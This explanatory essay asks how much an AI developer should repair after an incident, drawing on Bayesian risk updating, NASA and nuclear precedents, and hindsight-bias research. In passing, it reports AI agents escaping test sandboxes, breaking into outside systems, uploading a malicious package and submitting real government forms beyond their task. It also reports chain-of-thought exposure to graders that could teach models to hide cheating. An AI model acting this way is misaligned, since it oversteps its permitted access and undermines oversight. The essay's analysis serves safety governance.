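# After an AI failure: fixing the cause, or every problem that looked as serious beforehand

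## The choice a team faces after a failure

When an AI system causes harm or does something its developer had forbidden, the developer has to decide how much to fix. The developer usually knows of other weaknesses in the system, some of which may have looked just as serious before the failure. It can fix only the weakness that caused the failure, or treat the failure as a reason to address the others too. Airlines, nuclear plants and software companies have had to make similar choices, and AI companies faced this one several times in 2025 and 2026.

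Suppose a company makes a coding assistant and a chatbot, and its safety team keeps a register of open problems. The register has seven entries:

- The closed-off environment where the company tests the coding assistant has a path to the internet, through the service that fetches software packages.
- Passwords for internal systems sit in test logs that the assistant can read.
- In some training exercises, the program that scores the model can also see the model's written-out reasoning.
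- The monitoring software skips very long sessions.
- The chatbot agrees with users who hold dangerous false beliefs.
- The filter for dangerous requests works badly in languages with few speakers.
- Withdrawing a faulty release takes a full day.

One Friday night the coding assistant finds the path through the package service and copies test files to a public website. An engineer closes the path within the hour. On Monday the team has to decide what else to change. It has no more staff than on Friday, and some of the other six entries had looked at least as bad as the one that failed.

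### Agents, sandboxes and graders

The coding assistant is an *agent*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, take in information and act on its own to pursue a goal. An agent consists of at least one AI model and software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser.

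A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment where developers let an agent act without touching anything real, but agents sometimes get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July of that year. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

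Developers train many of these models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. A *grader* produces the scores used to calculate the reward. It can be a simple program that checks whether code runs, or a second language model that reads a transcript of the attempt and scores it. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses the word in the second sense in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

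The "CoT" in that title is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Safety researchers read it for signs of what the model is trying to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, read the chain of thought of Claude Mythos 5 after the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. This kind of evidence becomes less useful if a grader can see the chain of thought during training. If the grader marks down attempts in which the model admits to cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without admitting it, which is why the register includes its third entry.

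### What counts as an incident

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the process that builds it, causes harm or breaks a rule its developer set. Official definitions differ on whether an incident requires harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it causes harm, meaning injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) applies both terms to agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds two camps, one that requires actual harm and one that doesn't. The EU's AI Act is in the first camp with the OECD, because it defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that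 has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's law SB 53 combines the two approaches. Most of its categories require death, injury or some other harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

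The definition from NIST, NSA and CISA depends least on harm. It describes a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not it affects anyone outside. Deciding what to repair requires a definition this broad, because a team faces that choice as soon as a rule is broken. The definition also has to cover mistakes in how the model is built. If a grader reads reasoning it should never have seen, the engineers made the mistake, and the model may have done nothing wrong.

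A 2026 case involved a lot of rule-breaking but almost no damage. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model searched for the real form, found it on a live State Department site, and submitted it. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with a partly completed visa application. The department processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems.

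That was an incident, because the model broke the bounds of its task. It was arguably also a *near miss*, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a later safeguard held. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly defines a near miss as an unwanted event that caused no loss but could have done so "under different conditions or in a different environment". Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses among the field's open problems. The boundary matters a good deal for deciding what a company must report, but less for deciding what to repair, since in both cases the team has learned that a weakness can be triggered.

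A *known issue* is a weakness that someone in the organisation had recorded before the incident. An unrecorded worry that an engineer recalls after the damage is public doesn't count. Even with a record, it can be unclear whether an issue was known, because the record may describe a milder form of the problem than the one that caused the incident. For example, Anthropic traced its models' behaviour in several cybersecurity incidents partly to a disregard for evidence that they were on the real internet, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had already described milder forms of both in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' behaviour and risks.

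### Severity beforehand and harm afterwards

*Ex ante severity* is how serious an issue looked before anyone knew the outcome. The formula is *s* = *p* × *h*, where *p* is the probability that the issue would cause harm over some fixed period, such as the coming year, and *h* is the harm it would do. An issue with a 1 in 100 chance of costing $10 million has an ex ante severity of $100,000, and so does an issue with an even chance of costing $200,000. Before either fails, a team that goes by expected cost has no reason to prefer repairing one over the other. After one fails, that one will look more serious.

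The harm a failure causes can be a poor guide to the severity of the fault behind it. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, gives an example. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the automation failed partway, so they ran it again. The list of machines to process was now empty because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Responses slowed slightly, but very few users noticed because Google had planned for enough spare capacity elsewhere. Reinstalling the machines took two days.

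The bug had only a minor effect on users, but it was one of the company's worst problems when judged by the harm it could have caused at a business with less spare capacity.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up severity scoring for incidents and near misses before anything goes wrong. This is sensible, but it won't supply ex ante severity, because the agencies base severity partly on how far an incident affected internal or external systems. The score therefore describes an event that took place, and is little help in judging the six entries in the register that haven't caused a failure. To compare those six with the one that did, the team needs ratings of the issues themselves, preferably dated.

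### Stopping the damage and changing the system

Closing the path on Friday night was incident response. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes incident response as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident, often under heavy time pressure. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that understanding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. It recommends a short-term containment plan that sets out in advance what to do with the system in the meantime.

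*Remediation* means the lasting changes a developer makes after an incident, and the choice on Monday is only about these. A team can shut down every sandbox it owns in the emergency and still settle on a narrow repair, or it can take a small emergency measure and then spend months rebuilding.

The team normally describes its remediation in a *postmortem*, a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. Google expects a postmortem to quantify the impact and identify both the root cause and the trigger. In the disk case, the trigger was the second run of the automation, and the causes were the bug and the weak limits on how many machines one operation could take offline. Each planned change needs an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state. AI companies have begun to publish similar documents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* aims to reconstruct what the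 company's agents had done, explain why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence.

### Four policies

"Prevent a recurrence" leaves open a recurrence of what. There are at least four answers, each with its own rule for what the team repairs:

1. The *cause-only rule*: repair only what produced the incident.
2. The *same-fault policy*: repair every instance of the fault that failed, wherever it exists.
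3. The *same-cause policy*: repair every fault, of whatever kind, that has the same underlying cause.
4. The *equal-severity rule*: repair every known issue whose ex ante severity was at least that of the issue that failed.

Under the cause-only rule, the team in the example keeps the path closed permanently and perhaps adds a test that raises an alarm if it reopens. The rule can allow several fixes, because an incident rarely has one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the contributing factors into features of the system, features of the context and cognitive errors by the agent. The errors lead most directly to the incident, but they arise from the other two. If malicious text on a website misleads an agent, the developer can clean up the agent's inputs, block the website, or do both. These are still cause-only repairs as long as they address factors that contributed to this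 incident, at the point where they contributed.

Under the same-fault policy, the team checks every other sandbox in the company for the same path. Nuclear engineers call this an *extent of condition* review. Redwood Research describes an AI example in which OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when training had exposed a model's chain of thought to a grader. OpenAI ran it on past training runs and found cases in several released models.

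Under the same-cause policy, the team must first explain the failure. Suppose the path existed because engineers could change test machines without a second person checking their work. The missing check could also explain the passwords in the logs, a different fault in a different place, so the team fixes those too, along with any other faults it finds from the same cause. The search for such faults is called an *extent of cause* review.

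Under the equal-severity rule, the team goes back to the register and ignores causes. If it had rated the exposed reasoning and the agreeable chatbot at least as high as the leaky sandbox, it now repairs both, even though neither involves sandboxes. The rule uses the failed issue's rating as the threshold, so if nobody had recorded that issue, someone would have to reconstruct its rating.

The same-fault and same-cause policies lie between the other two in that they cover more than the incident, but only problems connected to it. They aren't stages on the way to the equal-severity rule, because each can cover problems that the rule leaves out. If the team had rated the passwords as a small problem, it would fix them under the same-cause policy but not under the equal-severity rule. The same-fault policy could also cover a second leaky sandbox that nobody had noticed, which the equal-severity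 rule would miss because it applies only to problems in the register. A team could well adopt more than one of these policies at once.

The equal-severity rule has no identifiable author in the AI literature. Safety researchers came close to it in 2026, after the discovery that Anthropic had more than once accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that after the earlier error the company should have reworked its development process to prevent another exposure, "and probably more broadly as well". This goes well beyond cause-only repair, but it is still a same-cause argument, because the unreliable process is behind the wider set of problems too. The post does not propose that Anthropic rank its unrelated known issues and fix those that had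 looked as serious.

Proposals for regulation also start from causes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has called for independent root-cause investigations of agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency help amend AI providers' security and safety procedures after an incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that regulators require developers to plan fixes for failures, check that the changes happen and spread the lessons across the industry. A developer could meet that requirement with a plan to fix only the cause of the failure, or with a plan to fix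 every problem that looked as serious beforehand.

People who agree on the facts of the Friday incident can still disagree about whether to fix the agreeable chatbot now. A defender of the cause-only rule can point out that the team had already reviewed that issue and decided it could wait, and that a leak in a sandbox is no evidence about chatbots. A defender of the equal-severity rule would answer that the team had made the same decision about the sandbox before it leaked.

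## What one failure says about the problems that did not fail

To point out that the team had also decided to leave the sandbox alone is to appeal to consistency. If the path through the package service is now worth closing for good, the team needs a reason to treat an issue that looked just as bad last week any differently. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The failed issue is worth repairing because of the harm it would otherwise do in future.
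2. If two issues threaten the same expected harm and cost the same to repair, either both are worth repairing or neither is.
3. Another issue on the register threatens the same expected harm as the failed one and costs the same to repair.
4. So that other issue is worth repairing too.

Premise 1 is hard to reject, since no repair undoes Friday's damage. Premise 2 is an ordinary rule for spending money, and it applies only where the costs match. Premise 3 is the weak point because it is about the harm the issues threaten now, while the equal-severity rule goes by how they looked before the incident. Issues that deserved equal ratings before Friday can deserve different ones afterward.

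Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team gave each of the seven issues on its register a 1 in 14 chance of causing an incident in a year, or half an incident a year in total. It estimated that an incident from either the sandbox path or the agreeable chatbot would do $2.8 million of harm, so each had an ex ante severity of $200,000 a year. Repairing either one would cost $230,000 in engineers' time. The team left both alone, which was right by its own figures because neither repair would pay for itself within a year.

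### Lessons specific to the failed issue

One reply to the consistency argument is that the sandbox and chatbot problems are no longer equally serious, because the team has learned something new only about the sandbox. An engineer had guessed before Friday that an agent might find the path, and the team now knows that an agent can find it and will use it.

Anthropic drew a lesson of this kind from its cybersecurity incidents, which it considers more serious than the behaviour it had reported in its system cards. That is a good reason to give one issue higher priority, but it has no bearing on, say, a filter that works badly in languages with few speakers.

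The reply is sound but incomplete, because such lessons can also be reassuring. When Google's automation erased disks around the world, the company also learned that it had enough spare capacity to absorb the loss. A team that takes the details of an incident seriously has to be willing to lower its estimate of the harm as well as raise its estimate of the probability. It also has to separate what it learned from the mere fact that the failure happened, because knowing the outcome tends to make a failure look more foreseeable than it was.

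### The price of a second failure

Another reply is that repeating a failure does more harm than the first occurrence, through legal consequences or lost trust, so the problem that failed now threatens more harm than those that looked as serious beforehand. This is partly true, but the extra harm may not be limited to repeats of the same fault.

From 1 January 2027, New York's law on advanced AI lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The section does not limit "subsequent" to violations of the same kind, so a developer that failed to report one incident and later broke its own safety framework over something unrelated would apparently face the higher ceiling. A first violation therefore raises the potential cost of every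 other weakness that could lead to a violation, including unrelated ones.

In the example, this could be enough to justify repairing the chatbot. If Friday's leak and a chatbot failure both counted as violations, up to $2 million in extra penalties would raise the chatbot's severity from $200,000 to about $343,000, well above the cost of the repair. For real companies, the sums are small. A law firm's note on the statute, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, explains that an amendment cut the ceilings from $10 million and $30 million, and that the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An extra $2 million is less than half a percent of that. The penalties are for failing to publish required documents, making prohibited statements, failing to report incidents and failing to follow one's own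 framework, so an escaped agent isn't a violation in itself.

Trust probably matters more to a developer, and here outsiders decide what counts as a repeat. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* groups three cases in which Anthropic exposed models' reasoning during training. One seems to have come from unclear priorities inside the company, and the other two from separate technical errors. A company that had fixed only the cause each time could truthfully say that no fault had recurred, but it would have got little credit. Outsiders lose trust over failures that look alike to them, a wider group than the cause-only rule covers and a narrower one than the equal-severity rule covers. After a sandbox leak, the passwords in the test logs are more likely than the chatbot to embarrass the company as "another security failure".

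### Bad luck

The strongest objection to the consistency argument is that the team may have been right that the seven issues it left alone were not worth repairing, even though one of them later failed. If the ratings were exactly right and the issues in the register were expected to cause half an incident per year, there was still a 39% chance of at least one incident that year.

Reacting to every such event would lead to some bad estimates. In *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) describe a bank facing an event that occurs once in a hundred years on average. The event happened to occur in the two years since the bank began collecting data. From that data alone, the bank would estimate a rate of once every two years, which is fifty times too high. They add that the bank should still take the event into account, using a method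 discussed below.

The leak may have been bad luck, but that is an odd defence of the cause-only rule. If only luck separates Monday from Thursday, the sandbox path still threatens $200,000 a year and still costs $230,000 to repair, so the team should leave that alone too. Hardly anyone would propose this. A team that pays for a permanent repair must think something has changed. It may have learned something about the path, expect a second leak to cost more, or have found a cheaper fix. Or it may have concluded that it rated the path too low, in which case it matters who else contributed to the same set of ratings.

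### Ratings with a common source

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven astronauts, and investigators traced the accident to rubber seals in its solid rocket boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether the organisational weaknesses behind the accident were confined to the boosters. To find out, he examined parts that hadn't failed, including the shuttle's three main engines.

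Feynman found a similar decline in the standards for the engines. NASA seems to have started by requiring two sample engines to run for twice as long as the engine it wanted to certify. By the time of the accident, the limit for certain turbine blades was 1,375 seconds at full power, and engineers had already seen a crack at 1,375 seconds. Officials then stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that broke, so by definition no engine had failed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of the engines causing a mission to fail at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman thought the engineering itself was generally good. The error was in how the organisation accepted risk, and it affected both the engines and the boosters.

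The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body that audited NASA's safety review after the accident, found a similar bias in the paperwork. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or end its mission, and each part needed a written justification before it could fly. The auditors thought that, in justifications across the whole list, NASA leaned towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

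A failure should raise concern about the other issues when their ratings could share the same error. If the same three people rated the whole register in one afternoon, or if every rating assumed that the monitoring software would catch an agent in time, a mistake in one rating is some evidence, though possibly weak, of a mistake in the rest.

### The shared-error calculation

Let *m* be the factor by which the team's ratings understate how often incidents happen. An *m* of 1 means the ratings are right on average, and an *m* of 2 means incidents happen twice as often as predicted. The same *m* applies to the whole register because one process produced all the ratings.

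Before any incident, the team's best guess is that *m* equals 1, but it isn't sure. A gamma distribution with shape *k* and rate *k* describes this well because it covers only positive numbers and has a mean of 1. Its variance is 1/*k*, so a small *k* means that people have little confidence in the ratings. For a given *m*, the number of incidents, *N*, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unconnected events. Its mean is *m* × *μ*, where *μ* is the number of incidents the ratings predicted for the period.

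Bayes' rule combines the two. The gamma distribution is proportional to m^(k−1) · e^(−km), and the probability of seeing *N* incidents is proportional to m^N · e^(−μm). Their product is m^(k+N−1) · e^(−(k+μ)m), which is another gamma distribution, with shape *k* + *N* and rate *k* + *μ*. Its mean is the team's new estimate:

estimated *m* = (*k* + *N*) / (*k* + *μ*)

Shevchenko and Wüthrich use the same kind of update to combine experts' estimates of bank losses with the losses that banks record. Starting with *k* = 2 is like having already seen two incidents over a period in which the ratings predicted two. The team then adds the number of incidents it actually had to the top of the fraction and the number it predicted to the bottom.

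A lower value, *k* = 0.5, suits a team that can give a plausible average but knows little else. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Atwood (1994) derives a gamma distribution with shape 1/2 for analysts in this position and describes it as "equivalent to half a failure".

With half an incident predicted for the year (*μ* = 0.5), the formula gives:

| Incidents in the year (*N*) | Confidence in the ratings (*k*) | Estimated *m* |
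|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

After one incident, a team with moderate confidence in its ratings (*k* = 2) should make a modest change, raising its estimate for every issue on the register by a fifth. The chance that incidents are more than twice as common as the ratings implied rises from 9% to 12%.

With weaker ratings, the same incident raises every estimate by half, because there was less behind the ratings to begin with.

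If the ratings were right, the probability of three or more incidents in a year would be only 1.4%, so three incidents would be hard to attribute to luck. They would double the estimated incident rate and raise to 44% the chance that incidents are more than twice as common as predicted.

A year with no incidents lowers the estimate by a fifth, as much as one incident raises it. If a quiet year follows the year with one incident, the total is one incident against one predicted, and the estimate returns to exactly 1. But the team should lower its estimate after a quiet year only if it would have noticed a failure. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the training signal, and OpenAI later found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs too. The count had been zero because nobody had found the cases yet. Feynman objected to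 a related mistake at NASA, where hot gas had eroded the booster seals on earlier flights. The design didn't allow for erosion, but officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were good enough. If they had counted each erosion as a near miss, the same flights would have raised their estimate of the danger.

### Shared or separate errors

For the team in the example, a shared factor of 1.2 raises the severity of the sandbox path and the chatbot from $200,000 to $240,000 each. Each repair costs $230,000, so both are now worth making. The example deliberately uses a repair cost close to the severity. If each repair cost $150,000, the team should have fixed both problems before the incident, and if each cost $400,000, it should leave both alone even now.

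The result changes if different people rated each issue by different methods, because each rating then has its own error. Each issue needs a separate calculation, using its own prediction of 1/14 of an incident. With *k* = 2, the failed sandbox path rises to (2 + 1) / (2 + 1/14), or about 1.45. The chatbot, which has just gone a year without failing, falls to 2 / (2 + 1/14), or about 0.97. The path now puts about $290,000 at risk, and the chatbot about $193,000. The team should repair the path and leave the chatbot, the same decision as under the cause-only rule.

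Most registers will fall somewhere between these. If security engineers rated the sandbox path, the passwords and the monitoring software, while a separate team rated the other four, the leak counts against the security engineers' ratings only. They had predicted about 0.21 incidents from their three issues, so with *k* = 2 their estimates rise by about 35%, more than if the leak had counted against every rating in the register, and the other team's estimates fall by about 12%. It therefore helps to find out who rated what before debating how much to repair. Redwood Research made a similar judgement about Anthropic. Its post faults the development process but doesn't treat the exposures as representative of the company's wider safety work, because preserving readable reasoning wasn't one of Anthropic's top priorities. Redwood suggests that Anthropic probably tries harder on the parts its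 safety case depends on.

A shared factor multiplies every rating by the same number, so it leaves their order unchanged and gives no special status to issues rated the same as the one that failed. If an issue had the same repair cost and a severity of $195,000, its severity would rise to $234,000 and it would also become worth fixing, but the equal-severity rule would leave it out. A shared error is a reason to fix more than the cause of the failure, but it doesn't by itself justify setting the cutoff at the failed issue's old rating.

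### What nuclear accidents add

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where researchers have compared such predictions with a whole industry's record. Engineers map the sequences of faults that could lead to an accident at a plant and estimate how often each will happen. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) took the most cautious of the usual figures, one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the industry would have had roughly one such event by then, but they counted three to five. They also counted two to four large releases of radioactivity, compared with a predicted 0.1.

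They warn that numbers this small can't support broad conclusions, and the formula supports this. With one event predicted and *k* = 2, *m* is 1.7 after three events and 2.3 after five. Much of that range comes from a dispute about how to count events. Three reactors at Fukushima melted down after one earthquake and tsunami, and the Poisson model assumes unconnected events, so it's safer to count them as one. Similarly, one of Anthropic's technical errors exposed the reasoning of three models, and counting it as three incidents would greatly overstate the case against the company's ratings.

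The comparison also suggests how careful people working separately can make the same error. According to Sornette and colleagues, the standard method treated each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment and neglected disasters that strike a large area at once. Conscientious analysts at every plant would all leave out those disasters if they followed that method. Ratings made by different people can likewise share an error if everyone used the same template.

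The template may also get the size of the harm wrong, and *m* covers only frequency. Using 99 nuclear events with recorded losses, Sornette and colleagues estimated that accidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the predictions implied. They suspect that the models left out how one failure sets off another. A team could predict well how often things go wrong and still badly underestimate the worst failures.

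How much one accident should change a risk estimate depends heavily on how much of the past record still applies. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted partial meltdowns too, which made Fukushima the tenth event in about 14,500 reactor-years. In a Poisson-gamma model like the one above, Fukushima raised the estimated accident rate by only 7 to 8%, because one more event makes little difference to such a long record. But that model gives a reactor-year from the 1960s the same weight as one from 2010. When they used a model in which the rate can change over time and each year's risk is linked to the next, the same accident raised the estimated risk for the following year about tenfold.

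A tenfold jump from one event is hard to take at face value, and the gap between the two answers reflects the models more than the reactors. The direction of the difference still matters to an AI developer, because its models and tools may change within months, and years without a failure in systems it no longer uses are weak evidence about the ones it runs now. If it includes those years in *μ*, it will underestimate the importance of a new failure.

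### The best case for repairing only the cause

A defender of the cause-only rule can accept all of this and still object that severity ratings are guesses, whereas the failure is known to have happened. At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If informed people in one organisation can differ by a factor of a thousand, rating two issues as equally severe means very little. The record of actual failures was a much better guide. Feynman reports that a range safety officer reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care.

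The calculation with separate errors supports this. When one of two equally rated issues fails, the ratio between their new estimates is 1 + 1/*k*. With *k* = 2, the failed issue now looks 1.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the other. With *k* = 0.5 it looks three times as likely, and with *k* = 0.1, which stands for ratings close to worthless, eleven times. The less the team trusts the ratings, the higher it should rate the failed issue relative to the others. Under the equal-severity rule, the team still spends its money according to the original ratings, even though the incident has just given it reason to doubt them.

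I think this is a strong argument for repairing the failed issue first.

The failure is a stronger reason to fix its cause than to stop there, because both rules include that repair and differ only on the other six issues. Weak evidence about the chatbot doesn't show that it is safe, but it does mean that a team could waste a lot of money on a wide repair guided by bad ratings.

NASA faced this problem after *Challenger*. The presidential commission told it to review every item in its top severity classes, not only the booster seals. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes how the agency withdrew all waivers for items whose failure could cause the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and made each project apply for them again. But the classes were based only on the worst effect a failure could have, not on its likelihood. The National Research Council warned that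 giving all the top items equal attention could harm safety, because some were extremely unlikely to fail and would distract senior managers from the ones that mattered. It recommended ranking them by probability as well, and NASA developed a system for doing so.

Withdrawing a waiver is much cheaper than redesigning a part, and it suits cases where a failure has cast doubt on the ratings without showing which are wrong. For the team with the register, it would mean closing the sandbox path and having someone new rate the other six issues before paying for more repairs. NASA engineers had started most of their redesign work before the review began. According to the National Research Council, the review went on to turn up several more items for NASA to deal with before the next flight.

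## How knowing the outcome distorts reviews

Asking someone new to rate the other six issues helps less than it seems to, because by Monday the new rater has also heard about the leak. Psychologists have measured the effect of such knowledge since the 1970s. When people know that something happened, they think it was always likely. They also see those who accepted the risk as careless, though hardly anyone would have questioned the same decision if it had turned out well.

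### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence naming one outcome as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

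Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with four events and about 370 students, making 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who didn't know how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read of a British victory gave them 57%. On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was largest for the outcomes that had looked least likely.

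Raising the estimate isn't always a mistake, since a result can be evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which he told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points too high.

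The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won thought this mattered a lot, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. Similarly, an old message in which someone wondered whether the package service could reach the internet will look like a clear warning after the leak, even if it was one of several hundred such messages at the time.

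Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, substantial for a psychology experiment. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that success and two failures, one by Pinto (2024) and one by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that the original is hard to replicate. Both failures added a test of depressive symptoms to the same experiment, so they may come from related work. The bias is probably real, because many other experiments have found it, but its size shouldn't be assumed to be 10.8 points in every case.

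### What this does to the register

If nobody had written down a rating for the sandbox path before Friday, the team would have to reconstruct one. In the earlier example, the correct figure was a 1 in 14 chance of an incident, or $200,000 a year. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the team will misremember the chance as 2 in 15, and the severity will rise to about $373,000 a year. That is an increase of about 87%, compared with the 20% or 45% that the incident justified in the earlier calculations.

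The inflated figure then becomes the cutoff under the equal-severity rule. The chatbot, still at $200,000, no longer qualifies for repair, and probably nothing else on the register does either. A team could follow the rule sincerely and still repair only the cause.

The issues that didn't fail may also come to look safer than they did before. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had, and if they believed it hadn't, they remembered giving it a lower one. An engineer who was quite worried about the chatbot in spring may honestly recall in autumn that it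 never seemed urgent.

### Outcome bias

People also judge a decision by its outcome even when they know exactly what the odds were. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of this *outcome bias*, each with 20 to 111 students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation kills 8% of patients. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good, although students gave both versions the same rating almost half the time.

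Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found the effect. They compared separate groups, so participants couldn't notice that only the outcome had changed.

In their third study, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate choices between gambles. The students rated a choice higher if the rejected option would have turned out badly, an effect about half as large as that of the actual outcome. This matters for a team with a backlog, because every repair it makes postpones another. If the team had spent the previous month on the language filter instead of the sandbox, that choice would look foolish after Friday, however sensible it was at the time.

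The last study tested whether outcomes affect whom people trust. Students imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them. Each of them would get $20 for every red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. So a partner who lost the first draw and then switched made a better decision than one who won it and then switched. But the students went by the winnings. Some didn't change their minds about letting the partner choose for them again, but when the partner won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

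An AI company could easily make the same mistake with its own staff. The engineer who postponed the sandbox repair may lose the authority to set priorities, while a colleague who postponed the chatbot repair for the same reasons keeps it.

Outsiders have a better excuse than the team for judging by results. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A regulator who has never seen the register can reasonably treat a leak as a sign of carelessness. The team can read the register, so it has much less need to infer anything from the outcome.

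### Near misses that look like successes

Outcome bias favours the decision-maker when a bad decision happens to do no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

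In their summary in *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley connect this to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, and NASA seems to have worried less about it with each safe return. Before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, officials had been reassured in the same way when shuttles returned safely with eroded booster seals.

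In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Anyone who relies on a register could miss this change, because an issue can keep its old rating while the team stops worrying about it.

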